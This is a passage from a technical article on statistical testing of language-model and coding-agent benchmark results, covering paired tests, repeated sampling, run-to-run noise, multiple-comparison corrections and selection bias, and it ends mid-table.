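A gap can be significant but unresolved because q reaches 1 only when the observed gap is 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Gemma-7B's lead over Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag has a chi-squared p-value of 0.049 but a q of only about one half. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, q contains no information beyond the p-value. But q is easier to interpret, because a q of one half means the benchmark would need to be about twice as large to detect such a gap reliably.

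Kotawala also checked the required number of questions, N*, on real results. For each of three pairs of models with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points, Kotawala drew N* questions at random from the benchmark 1,000 times and compared the models on each draw. The difference was significant in 80% to 83% of draws, depending on the pair, which is close to the intended 80%.

That test treated the gap on the full benchmark as the true one. With a new result, the true gap is unknown, and N* is only as reliable as the observed gap. Card and colleagues warn against using an observed gap to calculate the power of the experiment that produced it, because the result is the p-value in another form. Kotawala therefore uses q to judge the size of the benchmark, not to argue that a ranking is true or false. When planning a comparison, it is better to use the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

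### Calculators and paired data

Many power calculators assume two independent groups, and adapting their output to paired data can give the wrong number of problems. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.30. The paired formula gives 1,028 problems. Someone might instead multiply a calculator's per-group number by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. If the calculator gives 736, the result is 515, about half the number needed, because the 736 includes only one model's variance and the variance of a difference includes both.

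According to Kotawala, a formula from Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power, the program G*Power and the R package pwr all give 736. The Python package statsmodels gives 1,471, for which the shortcut works. The claim about pwr appears to be wrong, because its function for two equal groups calculates power from h√(n/2), where h is Cohen's measure of the difference, which also gives about 1,471. The example is still a useful check on any calculator, since two independent groups need about 1,470 problems each.

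Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but Miller states the planning formula for a paired analysis and subtracts the covariance.

The software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses a formula for two independent scores by default, so for a typical pair of models tested on the same problems, its estimate is about twice the number of problems needed. It also has a simulation option that allows for correlation between the models, but Chandrahas describes the correlation setting as a simplification that gives only indicative results.

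### Why significant gaps on small benchmarks are too large

Low power makes a real difference easy to miss. It also makes the significant results misleading, because only unusually large observed gaps are significant.

If A's true lead over B is six HumanEval problems and there are 24 discordant problems, as in Case 1, the exact test requires an observed lead of at least 12 for significance. Any significant lead for A is therefore at least twice the true lead. Researchers who publish only their significant comparisons will report gaps that are too large, even if they make no mistakes.

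Card and colleagues use the terms Type-M error for the factor by which significant results exaggerate the true difference, and Type-S error for the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign. For HumanEval with 10% discordance, the normal approximation gives:

| True lead (points) | Probability of a significant result | Average exaggeration if significant | Probability that a significant result favours the wrong model |
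|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5.9 times | 13% |
| 2 | 13% | 3.0 times | 2% |
| 4 | 37% | 1.6 times | below 0.1% |
| 6.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost zero |

If a new training method truly improves a model by one point, a statistically significant HumanEval result will on average show an improvement of about six points. About one significant result in eight will wrongly show that the method made the model worse.

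Card and colleagues simulated comparisons on a larger benchmark of 500 questions, with a true gap of two points and exactly one of the two models right on 10% of the questions. The power was about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power was nearly 80% and the factor was 1.1.

A reader can't correct a published gap by dividing it by one of these factors, because the factor depends on the unknown true lead. A barely significant six-point gain on HumanEval is still grounds for suspicion if similar methods usually gain one or two points.

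Choosing the top model on a leaderboard has a similar effect, even if nobody tests for significance. The leader is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect on 14 benchmarks. The method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranks the models again, and measures how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales the excess down to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

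The estimated excess ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems shared the lead at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot, it was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were below 0.9 points. Even with 10% discordance, a comparison on 500 tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 3.9 points or more, so most of those increases were far too small to establish that the new system was better.

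To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, picked the top-scoring model on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over 200 splits, that model's two scores differed by 2.38 points on a typical benchmark. The correction reduced the difference to 0.73 points. They acknowledge that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when the differences between models are about as large as the noise.

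### Using a larger benchmark

The most direct way to detect smaller differences is to use more problems. With 10% discordance, the minimum detectable difference is 6.8 points on HumanEval, 4.5 on MBPP+ (378 problems), and 3.8 on the two together. Similarly, Xu and colleagues estimate that halving a leader's excess score takes about four times as many tasks.

The extra problems must be ones on which the models can disagree, because problems that both models always solve leave the p-value unchanged.

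The researcher should also decide on the number of problems beforehand. Card and colleagues note that someone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant can always get one eventually.

### Combining several benchmarks

When no single benchmark is large enough, a researcher can combine several, but averaging the scores works poorly if the benchmarks differ greatly in size. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error is 3.9 points on HumanEval and 0.4 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The simple average of the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is much noisier than the MMLU score alone.

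Wang proposes combining z-scores instead. The z-score on each benchmark is the gap divided by its standard error, with a minus sign if the other model leads. The combined z-score is

z = Σ w_i z_i / √(Σ w_i²)

where w_i is the weight of benchmark i. Equal weights treat every benchmark as equally important, and weights of √N_i treat every problem as equally important. Wang recommends equal weights as a starting point, because different benchmarks may measure different abilities.

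Suppose A's true lead over B is 1.4 standard errors on each of four separate benchmarks. On HumanEval with 10% discordance, that is about 3.4 points. Each benchmark alone has 29% power, but combining the four gives an expected z-score of 4 × 1.4 / √4 = 2.8, which raises power to 80%.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) provides real results for such a calculation. It compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The z-scores below follow from the p-values in the paper:

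| Benchmark | Solved before training | Solved after training | p-value | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 0.059 | 1.89 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 0.028 | 2.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.029 | 2.18 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.089 | 1.70 |

With equal weights, the combined z-score is 3.98 and the p-value is below 0.0001. With weights of √N_i, SWE-Bench Pro dominates, the combined z-score is 3.23, and the p-value is about 0.001. Either way, the evidence is stronger than on any one of these benchmarks. Because the choice of weights changes the p-value, researchers should make it before seeing the results.

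The paper uses another method, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares success rates within each benchmark and then pools the differences. The test gives a p-value of 0.004 for the three task sets released after the training data was collected.

The p-values in the table come from a test for independent scores, although both versions of the model were tested on the same tasks. A paired test would not always give a smaller p-value. On Terminal-Bench 4, the trained model solved five tasks and the untrained model solved none, so the two versions differed on exactly five tasks, all in the trained model's favor. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.063 for that result.

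A significant combined result supports the claim that a model is better on the weighted mix of benchmarks. It doesn't show that the model is better on each one, or by how many points. The formula also assumes that the benchmarks contain different problems. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same problems, so they don't count as two benchmarks.

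## Sampling each problem several times

A researcher who has no more problems to add can still sample more answers to the existing ones. Averaging over these answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

### What extra answers buy

If a model answers each of N problems K times, the variance of its average score is

Var(score) = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

Miller works this out for the model whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where prediction variance makes up two thirds of the total. With K answers per problem, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-run value. On HumanEval, that gives:

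| Answers per problem | Reduction in variance | Standard error (points) | Score step (points) | Standard error in score steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.9 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 18 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 740 |
| No limit | 2/3 | 2.3 | none | none |

The first three extra answers per problem remove half of the original variance, and the next 196 remove less than another sixth of it. The score step, however, keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to K. The same happens on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts how many of five attempts at each task succeed. Five attempts at 66 tasks give a step of 0.30 points, but if difficulty is evenly spread, the standard error is 4.2 points, compared with 6.2 for a single run.

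Miller advises raising K until the prediction variance divided by K is much smaller than the data variance. In the example above, ten answers per problem reduce it to one fifth of the data variance. When comparing two models, the relevant data variance is that of the difference between their scores. This is usually much smaller, so it is worth collecting more answers for a comparison than for a single score.

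### From K answers to a test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the temperature at which people will use the model, not a lower one chosen to reduce noise.
2. Draw K answers to every problem from each model, with a new random seed each time.
3. For each problem, calculate the share of A's answers that pass and subtract the share of B's answers that pass. If four of A's five programs pass and two of B's do, the difference is 0.4.
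4. Average the N differences to get A's lead.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the N differences by √N to get the standard error. The lead is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The sign test doesn't suit these data because it counts a difference of 0.4 on one problem the same as a difference of 1. However large K is, there are still only N differences to test.

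In Case 1, A led B by six problems, or 3.7 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Suppose those results came from one sampled run of each model. Both models then answer every problem ten times, and A's average lead is still 3.7 points. If the data noise in the difference has a standard error of 1 point, the new standard error is 1.3 points and the p-value is 0.006. If the data noise has a standard error of 2 points, the new standard error is 2.1 points and the p-value is 0.08. Whether ten answers are enough depends on how much the gap between the models' pass rates varies from problem to problem.

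### How far the required gap falls

For typical pairs of models that solve about half of HumanEval, Wang gives these figures:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging help about equally on their own, and much more together. Pairing cancels most of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise, and averaging does the reverse.

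The last row describes what is left when averaging has removed nearly all the prediction noise. With fewer answers, the gap needed is larger. If the paired, single-answer standard error is 3.9 points, of which data noise accounts for 1 or 2 points, the thresholds are:

| Answers per problem from each model | Gap needed if data noise is 1 point | Gap needed if data noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
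| 1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

These are the smallest observed gaps that would be significant. For a true lead to have an 80% chance of being detected, it must be at least 2.8 points in the first case and 5.6 in the second, even with unlimited answers per problem.

Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. For pairs of different models, the data standard error was typically less than half of the prediction standard error. Averaging over the answers to each problem could therefore reduce the smallest significant gap to less than 45% of what it would be with one answer per problem.

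Averaging helps even more when the two models are closely related. Wang compares the SWE-bench Verified scores of two training runs, A and B, that start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model during training). B's curve is above A's throughout. With one answer per task, an unpaired analysis shows no meaningful difference, and a paired one gives a z-score of 1.7 (p = 0.09). Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises the z-score to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005).

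That increase is about what the formula predicts. Wang estimates that the data standard error in this comparison is about one sixth of the prediction standard error, so averaging five answers should make the total standard error 2.1 times smaller and raise 1.7 to about 3.6. With 36 answers, the two standard errors would be equal and the total would be just under a quarter of its original size. However, the five answers came from five slightly different models, so the result describes a stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint.

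Wang's online tables show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the total paired standard error is 1.9 points, but data noise alone would give only 0.22. On SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 0.25. Such low data noise suggests that many of the compared models are closely related, so it would be risky to assume it for models from different companies. Reducing the prediction noise on SWE-bench Verified to the level of the data noise would take about 74 answers per task.

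### Measuring the noise from a few runs

Many researchers measure prediction noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. With so few scores, this estimate is poor. If the scores follow a normal curve, the measured standard deviation falls within these limits 95% of the time:

| Runs | Lower limit (multiple of the true value) | Upper limit (multiple of the true value) |
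|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and change 32 web applications, reports three runs each for several commercial models. It calls Anthropic's Fable 5 the most stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in the overall grade, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more stable, because the three-run standard deviations of two equally noisy models would differ by a factor of six or more in about one comparison in twenty, and this experiment compared several models. *EvoWeb* warns that three runs give only coarse estimates, which also leave out the variation from the choice of the 32 applications.

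The results on individual problems give a much better estimate from the same runs. If p̂ is the share of a model's K answers to a problem that pass, then

prediction variance = K/(K−1) × the average of p̂(1−p̂) over all problems

Dividing this by N and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of a single run's score. Wang compares the two methods on simulated results for 100 problems and five runs, with every answer a coin flip. The variance estimate based on the five total scores is typically wrong by about 70%, and the one based on individual problems by about 3%. This means the first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second. The first is less accurate because it uses only five numbers, while the second combines separate estimates from all 100 problems.

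Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, could have used this method. They ran each baseline agent three times on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and used the standard deviation of the three pass@1 scores as a "noise floor". They applied this noise floor to modified agents they had run only once, which assumes that the modified agents are as noisy as the baselines. They checked this assumption in nine cases and found a problem in one, but standard deviations from three runs are too imprecise to make this a strong check.

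The problem-level method assumes that each answer varies independently. If a faulty server or a changed setting affects many problems in the same run, only the spread of the total scores will show it, so both estimates are worth calculating. In the HumanEval experiment by Song and colleagues, for example, some standard deviations were larger than independent answers could produce.

They also report gaps of 11.0 to 27.5 points between each model's best and worst runs. This gap is a bad measure of noise because it grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, ten runs span about three standard deviations on average, and 128 runs span more than five.

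#### The small-K correction

To find out whether more answers would help, one needs the data variance on its own. The obvious estimate is the variance of the N differences between the models' averages, but with few answers that variance still contains a lot of prediction noise. The correction subtracts it:

data variance of the difference = variance of the N differences − (A's prediction variance + B's prediction variance) / K

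Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of solving every problem, and each answers every problem five times. No problem favours either model, so the data variance of the difference is zero. The observed differences still have a variance of about 0.1, which on HumanEval would look like 2.5 points of data noise. Each model's prediction variance is 0.25, so the two sum to 0.5, and subtracting 0.5/5 brings the estimate back to zero.

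Adding more problems doesn't fix this error, because it is in the same direction on every problem. In Wang's test on MATH-500 with five answers per problem, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems.

The correction is only for separating the two kinds of noise. The significance test should use the uncorrected variance of the N differences, because the prediction noise that remains after K answers is part of the uncertainty.

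### Ten answers to one problem are not ten problems

Ten answers to each of 164 problems give 1,640 passes and failures, but Miller rules out pooling them as if they came from 1,640 problems, because answers to the same question are not independent draws. For Miller's evenly spread success probabilities, putting 1,640 into the usual formula as the number of problems gives a standard error of 1.2 points, when the correct value is 2.5. The smaller figure would be right for 1,640 different problems with one answer each.

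Pooling does less harm in a paired comparison, where much of the data noise cancels, but it still makes chance differences look significant. Take two models that are equally good on problems of this kind in general, with the HumanEval noise levels used above:

| Answers per problem | False positives if data noise is 1 point | False positives if data noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 29% |
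| 100 | 47% | 71% |

A correct test would have a 5% false-positive rate in every cell. With pooling, collecting more answers per problem raises the rate, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking after the real one has stopped.

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) pool answers this way. They translated 154 HumanEval problems into Gleam and MoonBit, two new programming languages that hardly appear in training data, and tested several techniques for helping models write them. Each model answered each problem ten times, usually at a temperature of 0.2. To compare a technique with the plain prompt, they applied McNemar's test to 154 × 10 = 1,540 pairs of results.

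If a technique has no effect on any of the 154 problems, each disagreement is a fair coin flip, however many of them come from the same problem. A low p-value from that test is therefore good evidence that the technique changes results on these problems. It does not measure how likely the technique is to help on other problems, because for that purpose there are 154 independent units, not 1,540.

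Their larger effects remain significant even in the worst case for pooling, where all ten answers to a problem agree. Adding five example programs to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score in Gleam from 7.60% to 15.45%, with an odds ratio of 8.56. These figures imply 137 pairs in which only the prompt with examples succeeded and 16 in which only the plain one did. In the worst case, these 153 disagreements would come from about 16 problems, split roughly 14 to 2, which gives an exact p-value of 0.004. A pooled split of 100 to 70 would also be significant at the 5% level, but in the worst case it would come from 17 problems split 10 to 7, with a p-value of 0.63. Giagnorio and colleagues could have avoided the issue by averaging the ten results for each problem and testing the 154 differences.

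### How much coding agents vary between runs

A coding agent takes many steps to complete a task, so small early differences between runs have more chance to grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds (also called harnesses) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts.

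The standard deviation of a run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Wang's tables imply that the prediction noise of a single SWE-bench Verified score is similar to that standard deviation, at about 1.3 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. For one pairing it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, though with ten runs each this could easily be chance. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts to change a Django class were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first inserted its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

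Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. They treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so these run counts apply to showing that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified itself. If data noise adds a standard error of 1 point to the difference, the smallest lead that nine runs can reliably detect on tasks of this kind rises to about 3.4 points. With data noise of 0.22 points, as in Wang's table, it stays close to two points.

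Variation is often larger on smaller benchmarks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested the same agents on a held-out part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the standard deviation of the score reached 4.5 points. *AgentLens* (2026), another coding-agent benchmark, ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Nearly all the variation in passes came from those 16, so repeating the rest gave little information.

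A benchmark's maintainers can remove some causes of this noise. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave every task an eight-hour time limit, and frontier models then rarely or never ran out of time. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable tests. Such repairs benefit every later evaluation, whereas averaging requires extra runs each time.

### Sampling seeds and training seeds

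A new sampling seed changes the model's answer, whereas a new training seed changes the model itself, for example through its starting weights or the order of its training data. Repeating the sampling is enough to show that one released model is better than another. Showing that a training method is better also requires repeating the training, because a single trained model might score well only because of a lucky seed.

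Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the question-answering benchmark NQ, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, and on HellaSwag fewer did. A significant difference between two such models can mean that one really is better, but it isn't evidence for any method.

Variation between training seeds also needs a different calculation, because one seed can make a model better or worse on many problems at once. The method based on individual problems underestimates this variation. Measuring it requires training several models with different seeds and looking at the spread of their scores.

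*The Resolution Hypothesis* provides a close parallel that involves no training. It studies agent evolution, in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or tools and keeps the versions that score highest. The model's weights don't change, but each run of the process still ends with a different agent. Zeng and colleagues carried out 1,030 such runs and tested each resulting agent many times, so they could separate two standard deviations:

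- σ, the variation when they tested the same agent again, was between 1.0 and 4.5 points.
- τ, the variation in true quality between agents from separate runs of the same method, was between 0 and 12.3 points.

If R independent runs of a method each produce an agent, and each agent is tested on the benchmark K times, the variance of the average score on those tasks is (τ² + σ²/K)/R. Suppose τ is 3 points and σ is 4 points. Testing one agent once gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and testing it 16 times only reduces this to 3.2. Testing four agents from separate runs once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points with a quarter as many tests, but producing four agents takes four times as much work.

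In nine papers on agent evolution, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 independent runs of each method. In their simulation, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time when each was run once, compared with 25% for a random guess. Only six of the 171 published results they examined were averages over more than one run of the method.

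### Splitting a fixed budget

If a researcher can afford B answers from each model, then B = N × K, and the variance of a score or a difference becomes

data variance / N + prediction variance / B

The second term is the same however the researcher divides the answers among the problems, but the first gets smaller as N grows. The best plan is therefore to use as many different problems as possible, with one answer each, and to repeat problems only when they run out. They run out after 164 answers with HumanEval alone, or after 542 with MBPP+ added.

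*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on MMLU, where differences between questions caused most of the variance. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from choosing among more questions, more prompt wordings and more repeats. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, after which a larger budget brought no improvement.

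When the data variance of the difference is close to zero, as in Wang's comparison of training runs, repeats are almost as good as new problems. They are also usually cheaper, since nobody has to write and check them. If a new problem costs c times as much as one answer from each model, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of answers per problem as

K = √(c × prediction variance / data variance)

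With c = 50, K is 10 when the prediction variance is twice the data variance, and about 42 when it is 36 times the data variance.

Generating each answer can be expensive with agents. In the experiments for *Mid-Harness* (2026), a typical Terminal-Bench 2.1 task took 28 steps and 10.5 minutes, and the slowest averaged an hour. Because of the cost, the researchers ran each task only three times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 identical runs for each pairing of agent and model, but on a single task. Those runs show in detail how results vary on that task, but they can't show which agent is better at others.

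Repeating only some tasks can also be useful. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 LiveCodeBench tasks with five planned runs each and a limit of 1,100 answers. Its method runs every task once and then repeats 220 tasks chosen at random. If the repeats nearly always agree with the first results, the missing runs would probably have agreed too, and the interval can be narrow. With only one run per task, there would be no way to confirm the score, even if it were exactly right. In 15 of 16 tests, the method gave narrower intervals on average than drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals are for the score on those 880 tasks over the planned runs, so they don't include data noise.

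Another way to reduce the number of answers needed on a fixed set of problems is to sample more answers to the problems whose results vary more. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation. The researcher draws a few answers to every problem, estimates the standard deviation of each problem's results, and then divides the remaining answers among the problems in proportion to those estimates. Problems with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 would receive answers in a ratio of about 5 to 3 to 1. Each problem must still count equally in the final average.

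The first step can be unreliable when it uses only a few answers per problem. A problem with a success probability of 0.9 passes three times out of three 73% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it would get no more answers in the second round. Giving every problem a minimum share of that round avoids this.

### When a higher average does not mean a better model

With enough answers per question, even a tiny difference can become statistically significant if it is consistent. In an example from Wang, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, a test would almost never detect the difference, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. With around 375 answers per question from each model, a test would find B better about 80% of the time. B is better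 in this example, but the p-value doesn't measure whether one point matters.

A large difference in averages can also nearly disappear when a user takes several answers and chooses the most common one. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question can then do almost as well as one that is right 90% of the time. With 101 answers, the weaker model's majority is right about 98% of the time. For code, this requires a way to recognise that two programs do the same thing, such as comparing their outputs. Wang therefore recommends averages for most controlled experiments, but warns against relying on them when a change mainly affects how varied a model's answers are.

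The ranking can even reverse if a user can check the answers. Suppose A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, so B averages 50% and A averages 10%. A user with reliable tests could keep asking A until a program passed. After 44 attempts per problem, A would have solved about 99% of the problems, while B would still be at 50%.

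Repeated runs contain enough information to look for this. From the same ten runs per agent, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and pass^5 (five successes in five):

| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Devstral-2 leads on all three measures, by 29 points on pass@1, 23 on pass@5 and 34 on pass^5. When two models are a few points apart on pass@1, one may lead on pass@5 and the other on pass^5. The choice then depends on whether a user can check answers and retry or needs the first answer to work.

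## Why a significant difference can still mislead

The tests so far assume that the researcher made only one comparison, the problems are independent, the benchmark grades programs correctly, and both models worked under the same conditions. If any of these assumptions is false, two equally good models can show a significant difference far more than 5% of the time. Sampling more answers from each model does not fix this and can make a wrong result look more certain.

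### Making many comparisons

In 20 independent tests of equally good models at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Papers easily make that many comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, at least one pair will differ significantly about 63% of the time. The figure would be 90% if the pairs didn't share models.

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a p-value must be below 0.0025. For models that disagree on 24 HumanEval problems, as in Case 1, this raises the required lead from 12 problems to 16. It also raises the number of problems two models must disagree on before any result can be significant, from six to ten.

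Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the **false discovery rate**, which is the average share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the results up to and including that rank as significant. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, uses an equivalent form that multiplies each p-value by m/i, then replaces each product with the smallest one at its rank or any later rank.

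Suppose a researcher compares five new training methods with the same baseline:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

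Holm's method suits a paper in which each significant result will be reported as a finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a few false leads do little harm. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, whereas the other two methods work for any set of comparisons. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals on benchmarks with fewer than 100 items, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. This correction is almost the same as Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.00256 instead of 0.0025 for 20 comparisons.

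The number of comparisons includes those a paper does not report. Jadhav and colleagues tested 27 prompts, which form 351 pairs for each model, so the Bonferroni threshold for any pair chosen from them is 0.00014. The difference between two GPT-4o-mini prompts with a p-value of 0.004 does not meet that threshold. The difference between two GPT-4o prompts that scored 87.8% and 75.0% does meet it, since the reported odds ratio implies a split of 25 to 4, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0001.

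Kotawala applied the Bonferroni correction to the 40 comparisons of small open models. The correction roughly doubles the number of questions needed, and it raises the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14. Of the nine neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten, four are unresolved both before and after correcting for nine comparisons. Kotawala adds that these four remain unresolved after correcting for all 45 pairs, which is true, but a fifth pair also becomes unresolved. Separating the models in fifth and sixth place requires 5,786 questions before that correction and about 12,400 after it, more than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro.

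On crowded leaderboards, few gaps between models are statistically significant even before a correction. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and only three passed an ordinary significance test.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

A researcher who tries ten checkpoints, prompts or seeds and reports the best has also made ten comparisons, but readers see only one. The best score is partly luck. The table shows how large this effect is on HumanEval when all the variants and the baseline are equally good and any two of them disagree on 10% of the problems:

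| Variants tried | Average excess of the best score (points) | Chance that the best variant significantly beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 27 | 3.5 | 24% |

The 27 in the last row comes from Llama 4. According to Yang and Chen, Meta privately tested 27 variants of the model on a platform where users compare chatbots, and released the best one. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so picking the best of them inflates its score less than picking the best of 27 independent models would. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

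Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants there could be with a published lead still supported. One of the three significant leads is no longer supported if the company tried three or more variants. But a lead of about three standard errors on a newer version of the leaderboard, which was not among the 394, remains supported under every adjustment they show.

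Some papers disclose the selection. The appendix of *Lita* (2025), which introduces a simple coding agent, gives each of the agent's SWE-bench Verified scores as the maximum of four runs at temperature zero. The best of four equally good runs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above their true mean. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the run-to-run standard deviation on the same benchmark can exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With that much variation, taking the best of four runs adds more than 1.5 points on average. Averaging the four runs would have avoided this bias without requiring any more runs.

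Averaging is the right way to handle multiple seeds, but a model developer has to pick a checkpoint. They can choose it on other problems, such as MBPP, and then run only that checkpoint on HumanEval, once. The HumanEval result is then an ordinary single comparison, no matter how many checkpoints they chose from.

A leaderboard always produces a winner, but it can also show how uncertain that result is. When Xu and colleagues resampled the SWE-bench Verified tasks, each of the two tied leaders came first in only about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place system did in 26%. By their criterion, 13 of the 173 systems belong in the leading group.

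### Problems that share a source

The standard error shrinks as a benchmark grows because each new problem adds new information. A problem that closely resembles an earlier one adds less. For groups of m related problems, the variance of the score is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar a model's results are on two problems from the same group. The grouping has no effect if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, the design effect is m and each group counts as a single problem. Dividing the number of problems by the design effect gives the number of independent problems that would be equally informative.

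Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in different details. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates:

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
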